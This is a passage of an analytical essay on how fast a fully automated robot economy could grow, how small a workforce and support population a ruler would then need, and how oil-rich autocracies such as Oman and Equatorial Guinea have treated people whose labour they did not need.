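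### The von Neumann growth rate

Besides designing a machine that could copy itself, von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This rate is called the economy's *von Neumann growth rate*.

Suppose an economy makes nothing but machinery. It owns $100 million worth, which produces another $100 million worth each year. The work uses up $40 million of this in drill bits and other tools, and $10 million replaces machines that have worn out. The remaining $50 million adds to the stock, so the economy grows at 50 per cent a year. As a formula:

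*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

Here *a* is the value of the inputs used per dollar of output, *d* is the cost of replacing worn-out machines per dollar of output, and *k* is the value of the machinery needed to produce one dollar of output per year. In the example, *g* is (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) / 1, or 0.5. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by *g*, or about 1.4 years.

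If it took $2 of machinery to produce $1 of output a year, the growth rate would fall by more than half, to 0.2, because the economy would need twice as much machinery to grow by the same amount and would have twice as much to replace.

A real economy makes many things that depend on one another. Steelmaking takes electricity, and power stations contain steel. Input-output tables give a value of *a* for every pair of industries, and other official tables record each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. The three numbers then become three tables of numbers, **A**, **D** and **K**, and the formula becomes:

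(**I** − **A** − **D**)**x** = *g***Kx**

The list **x** gives the output of each industry, and **I** is the identity matrix, which takes the place of the 1 in the simpler formula. The left side is what remains of each product after the economy uses some as inputs and some as replacements. The right side is how much of each product the industries need to grow at rate *g*. Only one growth rate makes the two sides equal with every industry producing something, and the corresponding **x** is the mix of industries that can keep growing at that rate.

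### Doubling in ten and a half months

Binder made this calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-part series he posted on an online forum. The series is not peer-reviewed, and he wrote the technical appendices with a lot of help from AI.

The first part covers 398 American industries as they were in 2017. They had about $27 trillion of privately owned equipment and buildings, and Binder adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power stations. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that factories otherwise keep their 2017 methods. He also assumes that each robot body costs $30,000 and that the economy reinvests everything and has no foreign trade.

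His central case gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling time of about ten and a half months. This assumes that factories run around the clock, as they might in a war, except for stops such as maintenance. If they kept their present hours, doubling would take about 15 months.

In this economy, construction would make up almost 20 per cent of output, up from under 5 per cent today, and machinery 17 per cent, up from about 1 per cent. Making robots would account for only 1.4 per cent of output and running data centres 0.5 per cent.

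Binder then makes the assumptions less favourable. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Central case | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and installation take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

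Delays slow growth because a half-finished factory makes nothing, while its steel could have gone into machines that would already be making other machines. Binder assumes that materials sit unused for an average of six months before a building is ready, and for one month before equipment is ready. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average means about a year of construction, which is at the fast end for most factories today.

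The last row uses a standard economic model of how a society would divide its output between consumption and growth. In this model, the society ends up reinvesting a little over half of its output.

By Binder's figures, if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the central growth rate would fall by about 40 per cent, from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy would take 18 months to double. It would still grow much faster than any country's economy does now, but Binder says in his later article that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. Growth could fall further, because the amount of computing needed to replace a worker is uncertain by far more than a factor of ten.

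The result doesn't depend much on using American data. When Binder uses less detailed tables and treats labour as free, his growth rates range from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. He sets aside Britain and Ireland, whose much higher figures he attributes to problems with the data. He could not find reliable data for China but expects its growth to be somewhat faster, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

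In the third part of the series, Binder lets the economy change its methods, using only techniques that exist or have existed. A mine without people doesn't need offices, a payroll department or meals for workers. A machine doesn't need to last 30 years if the economy will be thousands of times larger long before then. Old methods can also be better than new ones. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers than a modern mill but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel, which is better if workers are cheap robots. With changes like these, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. He is confident that the economy could do without offices but much less sure how cheaply anyone could build short-lived machines.

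All these figures depend on the assumption that machines can do every job. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series for Forethought's podcast. Someone who reposted the interview commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal "very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. He writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He disagrees with people who think growth would be slow even with full automation.

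### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar also arrived at about a year, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. Their preferred estimate compares what American manufacturers own with what they add to the value of their materials in a year. It gives $5.4 billion of equipment and buildings and $2.6 billion of value added in 2022. Both figures must be in trillions, since Binder puts all private equipment and buildings at about $27 trillion, but the ratio between them is the same either way. At that rate, manufacturers would take about two years to produce as much value as they own. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which brings the doubling time down to a year or less. (The formula they print for this is upside down, but they do the calculation the right way up.)

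Their other estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot's maker can spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every few months, the maker would have to keep building new factories and pay extra to build them quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. They give this method less weight, and their final estimate is only that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

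The agreement between Binder's calculation and Davidson and Hadshar's is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that a robot economy would behave this way. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of equipment and output, and both calculations use data from the same government agency.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate later, as robot makers gain experience. They base their upper limit on the growth rate on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but unlike robots, they don't need chip factories to do it.

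Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly real factories increased production when demand suddenly rose. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber went from almost nothing to a full industry in four years. They think a similar surge in demand for robots could make production of established kinds, such as factory arms, double every 10 to 16 months. Without such a surge, production of factory arms has been doubling about every eight years.

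One industry can double in a year when demand from a government or a market is strong enough. But aircraft factories took workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy. In Binder's scenario every heavy industry has to double at once, and no country has ever done that in a year.

### Energy payback

The *energy payback time* of an energy system, such as a power station or a solar panel, is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

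If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and all the panels' output goes into making more panels, their number can't grow faster than a continuous rate of 100% a year, or doubling about every eight months. An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing faster than they do.

In the fourth part of his series, Binder applies the same idea to every industry. Steel mills contain steel, and so do the mines and machine works that supply them. The steel industry's payback time is how long it would take to make all the steel needed to double its capacity. The table compares an economy with today's energy mix to one that runs on electricity from solar panels.

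| | Today's energy sources | Solar electricity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payback time of power generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Payback time of machine-tool making | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time of iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Payback time of computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy, per year | 1.15 | 0.48 |

The first growth rate is higher than 0.788 because Binder has by now removed the offices and other equipment that only human workers need. Switching to solar power cuts it by more than half and raises the doubling time from about seven months to 17. Power generation becomes by far the slowest industry to reproduce, and its payback time of almost 1.6 years would alone limit the whole economy to a growth rate of 0.64 a year.

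Solar power also needs storage for the night. Using costs projected for 2030, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.68 a year for an economy on solar power with no batteries and 0.45 with four hours of batteries. One reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. An economy on nuclear power would grow at 0.50 a year.

Binder then asks how fast a solar power system could reproduce if engineers designed it only for that. Most of the material in a modern panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. His version lasts one year and is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll across the ground and staple in place. Batteries that work by rusting iron and turning the rust back into metal would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would carry power 1,000 kilometres. He calculates that the whole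 system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

Nobody has built such a system. Binder designed it with the help of an AI model. Its solar panels use *perovskites*, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers don't yet make into this kind of panel on a large scale. The biggest uncertainty in the batteries is a catalyst that must last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The ten-day estimate also leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels, cables and batteries. Including this energy and delays, Binder estimates that the system would take at least 16 days to double. With factories as heavily equipped as today's, it would take about a month.

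Even if the design worked, it would remove only one limit. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate in Binder's model would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the economy would still have to make machine tools and steel. He also thinks robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does, since they need longer supply chains.

### Oil, copper and tin

Binder expects only one resource, oil, to run short. The world has extracted nearly 1,600 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. He estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Building the same amount again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned during the build-up. An economy five times the size of today's would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than is left.

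Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last much longer. Factories can also turn either of them into oil. The main reason to stop burning them would be climate change, which a ruler might not care about.

Most metals are different because they stay in use. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in buildings and machines. Doubling the world's stock of equipment with today's methods would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Known reserves, the deposits worth mining now, contain 980 million tonnes. Geologists estimate 5 to 6 billion tonnes in all, including undiscovered deposits.

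The copper that remains is in poorer rock. Ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. Halving the percentage means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. In an economy five times as large as today's, miners would be working rock with 0.25 per cent copper and would need about twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. In an economy ten times as large, the rock would contain 0.15 per cent. At around 0.1 per cent, copper stops forming separate grains that a mill can pick out, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

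Poorer ores would barely slow growth in Binder's model, because mining metal is such a small part of the economy. He estimates that they would reduce the growth rate of 0.788 a year by about 0.02. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable needs to be thicker than a copper one but weighs about half as much, and aluminium makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust.

Some rarer materials would run short sooner if Binder's thin solar panels became the world's main source of power. The table gives the amounts needed, in millions of tonnes, for a system that supplies 18 terawatts, the world's present power use, and for two larger systems.

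| Material | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | Known reserves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Tin | 0.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 at most |

Caesium and iodine would run out first, at about four times the present power use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium. Tin would run out at about 27 times the present power use. He writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the world's land, but by his figures panels would exhaust today's reserves when they covered less than a fifth of it. To go further, miners would have to use poorer deposits or find new ones. These figures are also for equipment that lasts one year, so somebody would have to recover and reuse the metals every year.

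A critic of Forethought's note thought that the speed of mining mattered more than the amount of metal in the ground. On average, it takes over a decade to explore a deposit and show that it is worth mining, nearly two years to plan the mine and get permits, and more than two and a half years to build it and start production. A co-author of the note replied that a three-year wait doesn't prevent annual doubling. If demand for metal doubles every year, companies can open eight times as many mines every three years, and they can afford to because mines cost little compared with factories. This works for construction if the builders plan three years ahead, but it does less to answer the point about exploration. A ruler could do without the permits but would still have to find the ore before building a mine.

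### Replacement and a surplus

A ruler who wanted to do without a population might not need a robot economy to grow, although most of this argument is about how fast it could. The economy would have to replace its own machines and leave her enough to live on and defend herself with.

Suppose the machines in a robot economy could double in number every two years if they did nothing but make more machines. That is a growth rate of 0.35 a year. If 10 per cent of them also wear out each year, every 100 machines must make about 45 new ones a year, on top of replacing the materials and energy they use. Ten of the 45 are replacements, so the ruler needs about 22 per cent of net output to keep the economy at the same size and can use the other 78 per cent as she likes.

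The table repeats this calculation for slower and faster machines, again with 10 per cent wearing out each year.

| Doubling time if everything is reinvested | Net output needed for replacement | Surplus |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10.5 months | 11% | 89% |
| 2 years | 22% | 78% |
| 5 years | 42% | 58% |
| 10 years | 59% | 41% |
| 20 years | 74% | 26% |

Binder's estimates of the growth rate could be badly wrong without making much difference to the ruler. If the true rate were a tenth of his central estimate, the economy would take almost nine years to double, but the ruler would still have 44 per cent of net output to spare.

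How long the machines last matters more. If every 100 machines made 45 new ones a year and 30 wore out, instead of 10, replacements would take two-thirds of net output. If 45 wore out, replacements would take all of it. American equipment now loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value each year and buildings lose 2 to 4 per cent, partly because they go out of date. Today's robot hands wear out much faster. But robots make up so little of output in Binder's economy that it could replace them often, as long as the buildings, furnaces and power stations lasted.

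Energy would also be less of a problem for a ruler who was content to keep her robot economy the same size. A solar power system with a payback time of 1.6 years and a life of 25 years uses about 6 per cent of its output to replace itself, so the industry that limits growth most would hardly limit her. She would also have little reason to use panels that lasted only a year. Replacing them would take about 3 per cent of their output, but her robots would have to lay out the whole system again every year, which for 18 terawatts would mean covering an area about the size of Sweden.

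An economy that isn't growing also needs little new metal. Suppose its machines contain a million tonnes of copper, a tenth of them wear out each year, and robots recover 95 per cent of the copper from the scrap. The economy would then have to mine or buy only 5,000 tonnes a year.

One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the goods if output kept doubling, since nobody needs a new car every other day. A ruler who only wants to keep what she has doesn't need to find a use for that growth.

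These percentages show how much a working robot economy would have left over, but they don't show that it would work. If it lacked one essential kind of chip, or people to do one essential job that robots couldn't, it would eventually stop, however large its surplus had been. The percentages also don't show how big the economy would have to be. A network that makes its own gearboxes and chips may have to be enormous, and 22 per cent of its output could be more than a small country can produce.

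A surplus of 78 per cent could also easily feed a population the ruler no longer needed, so the machines' needs would not force her to let people starve.

### How long the change would take

A ruler would still need people while building the robot economy, so the speed of growth would matter most to her at the start. The second part of Binder's series starts with the current American economy, which makes too few machine tools and too little metal to grow at the maximum rate. He assumes that AI and robots can already do every job and that consumption stays at or above its present level.

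Energy production, which he treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, would then take about four years to double and another two to double again. These estimates assume half-year construction delays and that half of all output goes into investment. In a faster version with no delays, there would be tens of millions of robots within a few years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

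The ruler wouldn't have to convert the whole country at once. In a simpler model, Binder imagines investors building a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes and receives a fixed share of national output each year. If that share is 13 per cent, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve years. A ruler could spend 0.1 per cent of national output without cutting anyone's wages or pensions, and perhaps without many people noticing.

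The slower route would leave her dependent on her people for longer. For most of those twelve years, human workers would still grow the food, run the old power stations and staff the army. They could strike or refuse orders once they understood what she was building. She would also have to keep training new workers for some of that time, in case the robots were late.

A rival could force a ruler to expand her robot economy quickly. Suppose two states have fully automated economies of the same size and reinvest everything. One burns fossil fuels and grows at Binder's central rate of 0.79 a year, while the other uses solar power and four hours of batteries and grows at 0.45. After five years, the first economy is more than five times as large as the second, if its fuel lasts and stays cheap. The solar-powered state could then lose a war to its rival, even if it might otherwise have been able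 to replace its machines and maintain itself comfortably for centuries.

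## How large a population a few remaining jobs would require

These growth rates all assume that machines can do every job. Suppose they can do nearly every job, but people still have to replace cables in crawl spaces and fix faults that no robot has handled before. The ruler would then need a *residual workforce*, the people who do the work machines still can't. She would also need a *support population*, everyone who must be kept alive to maintain and renew that workforce. It includes the workers themselves, their children, and the people who feed, teach and treat them all.

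### One task in twenty

In Binder's example, people still do one task in twenty, so output can grow 20-fold before workers run short. By the same arithmetic, a ruler content with her present output would need only a twentieth of her workers. If she had 20 million industrial workers, she could do without 19 million of them.

If output doubled every year instead, she would need them all again in a little over four years, which is far too short to raise more people.

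Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the remaining tasks more weight. In their model, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit what the whole economy can produce. A factory with unlimited steel and software but only one electrician can't do more than that electrician's work allows. They call such tasks *weak links*. Leaving out some details, total output *Y* depends on the amount of each task that gets done:

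*Y* = (*Y*₁^*r* + *Y*₂^*r* + … + *Y*ₙ^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is close to 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes *r* negative. As machines do more of a task, its term then shrinks towards zero, so the scarce tasks determine the total. If machines did an infinite amount of every task except one, output would equal the amount of that one task.

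In one of Jones and Tonetti's long-run cases, machines become infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks and never do the other 5 per cent. Output then rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6. This is much less than Binder's 20, mainly because the formula holds fixed how much of the remaining tasks people do, whereas Binder assumes that the freed workers move into them. Elsewhere Jones and Tonetti also allow for this, and explain that automation concentrates the same amount of labour on fewer tasks.

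The table shows by what factor output would grow with and without such a move, if people started out spread evenly across all the tasks.

| σ | Freed workers do nothing | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's figure of 20 holds for fixed proportions. With Jones and Tonetti's value of σ, the same workers could support even more output, or a ruler could keep her old output with one worker in 72, if machines supplied unlimited amounts of everything else, though she would always need some workers. So a weak link might hold back growth for decades while employing very few people.

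However, 5 per cent of tasks means something different in the two arguments. Binder's 5 per cent is a share of the work people do now. Jones and Tonetti also count tasks that machines took over long ago, and they estimate that American businesses had automated 81 per cent of tasks by 2023. If people kept 5 per cent of all tasks, they would keep about a quarter of the tasks they do today. A ruler with 20 million industrial workers might then need 5 million of them instead of 1 million.

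The 81 per cent figure is not very reliable. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated in each decade, which they call their "heroic measurement". They use the same data to argue that weak links mattered in the past. If businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for any new tasks, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. With σ at 0.1, the loss would have been 57 per cent.

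### Which jobs would be left?

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to do for at least several more decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, accepts that people might keep some of these jobs, but not any needed "for expanding Elon Musk's empire". It predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Bottlenecks such as energy would remain, but more human workers wouldn't relieve them.

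Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model more generally for assuming that new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. A ruler who wanted to be independent of her workers would have another reason to do this. However, a task may have become a bottleneck because earlier research on it failed.

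Of the five examples, a robot economy would most obviously need the rewiring. Binder writes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast such an economy can grow. That is true if the economy employs nobody. But if an electrician still has to rewire the power station, she needs a doctor when she is ill and somebody to look after her children, so the power station depends on the jobs that Binder leaves out.

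### From a workforce to a population

A simple model shows how many people this could involve. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real country.

Suppose everyone lives to 80 and works from 20 to 60, and the same number of people are born each year. Half of the population, *N*, is then of working age. Industry needs *W* workers. Each resident also takes *s* workers to feed, teach and treat, so if *s* is 0.3, every ten residents need three such workers, including parents who stay at home with small children. The people of working age have to do both kinds of work:

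0.5*N* = *W* + *sN*, so *N* = *W* / (0.5 − *s*)

The table gives the results, in millions, if industry needs 1 million workers.

| *s* | Workers in food, teaching and care | Children and people over 60 | Total population |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.45 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The required population rises ever more steeply as *s* increases, because teachers and nurses also need teachers and nurses. If *s* reached 0.5, every worker would be needed to look after other people, leaving nobody for industry however large the population was.

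A million jobs could therefore give a ruler a selfish reason to support 5 million people. But if *s* is 0.3, the 20 million industrial workers she started with belonged to a population of 100 million. Automating 95% of their work leaves 95 million people she no longer needs, even though the other 5% of the work is still essential. She also doesn't need any particular 5 million people, so a miner's family in one province might lose its clinic because she decided to keep the miners in another.

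Robots that could farm, teach and nurse would reduce the required population further. If they lowered *s* from 0.3 to 0.05, the ruler would need 2.2 million people instead of 5 million, even if robots took over no industrial jobs. Binder expects robots to cook, clean and drive for people. Jones and Tonetti's examples suggest that small children and confused patients would be harder for robots to look after. A ruler who cared only about output could also lower *s* by putting 60 children in a class, as long as they still learned enough to do the work.

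Even if robots did all the caring, each worker would spend half her life too young or too old to work, so the total population couldn't fall below 2 million unless people worked longer. If they worked until 70, it could fall to 1.6 million.

The 5 million also include 1.25 million people over 60, who aren't strictly needed to renew the workforce. The ruler might still support them, because the people who run her power stations would probably object if she let their parents starve. Some grandparents look after children, which frees younger adults for other work.

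### Scattered jobs and rare skills

The same formula gives very different populations for different estimates of the workforce. Lee claims that filling the gaps between robots would take tens of millions of workers. If *s* is 0.3, a workforce of 20 million would need a population of 100 million. In her debate with Lee, Cotra asked about AI systems that needed only a thousand unskilled people, which would require a population of 5,000 at the same value of *s*.

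But *s* would probably be higher for a population that small. A town of 5,000 can't train its own surgeons, and a surgeon who moved there would have few patients. Scattered jobs would also raise *s*. If a mine needs ten people on site, they may need a nurse even if she is idle most of the day. The ten would also need some of the offices and meals that Binder, in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, cuts from automated mines.

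Rare skills could also raise the number. Suppose 50,000 of the million industrial jobs require a skill that only one adult in 100 can learn. Finding 50,000 such people would take 5 million working-age adults, and so a population of 10 million. If *s* is 0.3, a fifth of those adults would have no work that the ruler needed. She would still have to support them, or at least their parents, and send all the children to school, because she couldn't tell at birth which children could learn the skill.

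Better teaching would help her. If two adults in 100 could learn the skill, perhaps with an AI giving them instructions through an earpiece, the original population of 5 million would be enough.

### Twenty years to raise a worker

The formula describes a population that renews itself forever, but a ruler who expected robots to soon take over the remaining jobs wouldn't need to renew it.

Suppose a ruler expects full automation in 15 years. A baby born today would start work in about 20 years, too late to work for her. A ten-year-old would work for her for five years, and a 25-year-old electrician for all 15. If she cared only about their work, she would stop paying for nurseries first and primary schools soon afterwards, but would keep treating the electrician's injuries until shortly before full automation. Families and schools could therefore stop being useful to her years before workers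 did.

The forecasts in Cotra and Lee's debate fall on both sides of those 20 years. If self-sufficient AI arrived within ten years, as Cotra thinks more likely than not, most children now in primary school would never do any work that a ruler needed. If it took 50 years, Lee's median forecast, a baby born today could work for 30 years before it arrived.

Adults who already have jobs could fill the remaining ones for a long time. In the simple model, if nobody new started work, retirement would shrink the workforce by a fortieth of its original size each year. The table compares this decline with the work left for people if machines took over 2 or 4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

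| Years from now | Workers left if nobody new starts | Work left at 2% a year | Work left at 4% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 75% | 82% | 66% |
| 20 | 50% | 67% | 44% |
| 30 | 25% | 55% | 29% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in American business has been about 2 per cent a year since 1950, but more than 4 per cent in computers and software. If the ruler stopped training new workers, she would run short at once at the 2 per cent rate, but not for about 26 years at 4 per cent. Both results assume that output stays the same and that workers can switch to the remaining jobs. In the past, output has grown and businesses have kept hiring.

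If machines already did 95 per cent of the work, the ruler could wait even longer. Her 20 million industrial workers could fill the remaining million jobs for 38 years without new recruits, though by then the youngest would be 58.

### Disinvestment before the robots arrive

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills before machines can replace them, which they call *anticipatory disinvestment*. They describe a cycle in which spending less on training and more on AI leaves fewer skilled people, which makes automation more necessary.

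A similar argument applies to states, if they built schools partly because they needed workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues also credit investment in public education with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. An autocrat who no longer needed educated workers might therefore see schools as a threat to her rule as well as a waste of money.

Kulveit and colleagues infer this cycle from incentives and give no figures for it. Education spending and enrolment in 2025 and 2026 could be early evidence, but the totals can also fall because there are fewer children or because governments are short of money. If students moved from programming to nursing, that would suggest they expected only programming to lose its value. A clearer sign would be employers taking on fewer apprentices in trades that robots were about to enter, but as many as before in similar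 trades. For states, a clearer sign would be a government that could afford its schools but spent less on each pupil and gave automation as the reason.

### Why a ruler might keep the schools open

Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Raising a worker takes as long as the 20 years between those dates. If a ruler closed her schools because she expected AGI in 2030, and then had to wait until 2050, she would run short of electricians, and money wouldn't help unless she could recruit people raised in another country.

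She might not get much warning of her mistake either. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth is almost the same in all three for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the three futures diverges within a few decades.

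Training people could therefore be worthwhile as insurance. Suppose schools take 5 per cent of output each year, and a shortage of workers would halve output for as many years as the ruler would have funded the schools. She should then keep them open if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will need the pupils, so a ruler who was 85 per cent sure of full automation would still fund them. The loss could easily be this large if the missing workers did an essential task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that AI misuse can cause very large losses by damaging one link in a chain.

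A ruler who might need a million workers would have reason to educate the children of a few million people as insurance, perhaps with some to spare, but not the children of 100 million. Adults whom machines had replaced would also be a cheaper reserve than children, because many of them could retrain in a year or two.

The further automation had gone, the longer that reserve would last. If machines had taken over half of the work and progress then stalled, the existing workers could do the other half for 20 years. That is just long enough to raise a child, so the ruler would have to keep raising children from the start. If machines had taken over 95 per cent, she could wait 18 years before deciding whether to raise any more.

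## How rulers have treated people whose labour they did not need

A ruler who stopped raising workers would still have millions of people she didn't expect to need. No ruler has yet had robots that build robots, but some have relied on oil revenue instead of their people's work, and others have used workers raised in other societies. Their behaviour is the closest evidence we have on whether rulers stop supporting people they no longer need.

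### Oil money in Oman and Equatorial Guinea

A rentier state needs only a small workforce, many of them foreigners, to pump its oil. Political scientists disagree about how its government will treat everybody else. Rentier state theorists expect it to buy its people's loyalty with hospitals and schools, while those who model rulers' choices mathematically expect it to keep the oil money, because healthy, educated people would add little to its income and might organise against it.

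Rulers who did not need their people's labour have sometimes provided for them and sometimes neglected them. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each had a resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. By the paper's figures, deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman between 1971 and 2010, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

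These figures seem to mix infant mortality, which counts deaths before the first birthday, with under-five mortality, which counts deaths before the fifth. The table gives both for 2010. The infant figures are World Bank estimates from FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* and *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea*, and the under-five figures come from UNICEF's statistical profiles *Oman* and *Equatorial Guinea*.

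| Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before age one | 9.5 | 75.1 |
| Before age five | 11.7 | 109.4 |

Eibl and Hertog give child mortality figures of 9 for Oman and 109 for Equatorial Guinea, but the first matches the infant rate and the second matches the under-five rate. Using under-five rates for both countries, a child in Equatorial Guinea was about nine times as likely as an Omani child to die before the age of five, not twelve times as the two figures suggest.

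The dates are a bigger problem, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 but Equatorial Guinea produced very little until the mid-1990s. For most of the period, its ruler, Teodoro Obiang, had hardly any oil money to share or keep. Comparing the two countries at the same stage of their oil wealth is fairer. *Addressing the Threat of Chronic Diseases in Oman* gives an under-five mortality rate for Oman in 1970, and UNICEF supplies the other three figures.

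| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | Early in the oil boom | 26 to 28 years later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oman | 181 (1970) | 22 (1996) |
| Equatorial Guinea | 168 (1996) | 68 (2024) |

The figure for 1970 is rough. *Addressing the Threat of Chronic Diseases in Oman* (2008) also gives an infant mortality rate of 118 for that year, while FRED gives 165. According to the World Bank, child mortality across the Middle East and North Africa fell from 206 per 1,000 births in 1970 to 27 in 2010, so Oman would probably have improved a good deal even under a less generous ruler. But Equatorial Guinea, which started later and had better vaccines and medicines, did much worse with similar money.

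### Schools as an answer to rebels

For several years after finding oil, Oman looked much like Equatorial Guinea. Its ruler, Sultan Said, disliked debt and distrusted schools. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 he spent 75 per cent of his budget on defence, 1.3 per cent on health and 0.8 per cent on education.

Eibl and Hertog used British diplomatic records to work out what changed. In 1965 a rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman. The rebels were angry that Oman remained poor while it earned money from oil and its neighbours grew richer. By 1968 they were openly Marxist and wanted to overthrow the government of the whole country. In 1970 a second group attacked the army in the north, and that July the Sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

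Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Pupil numbers rose from 750 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also strengthened the army, which still took 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975. The rebels had lost by 1976. Qaboos wanted people to stop joining the rebels, and oil income let him pay for both teachers and soldiers. Nothing in this account suggests that he built the schools because he was short of skilled workers.

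One country with British advisers and a palace coup might be a special case, so Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea on countries around the world from 1950 onwards. They looked for movements that had mass support and posed a substantial threat to the regime. They compared each country that had such a movement with a weighted average of countries that had none, choosing the weights so that the average matched the country's schooling and health until the threat appeared. If the country then did better than the average, they attributed the difference to the threat. They counted a country as oil-rich if its oil income was consistently at least $500 per person.

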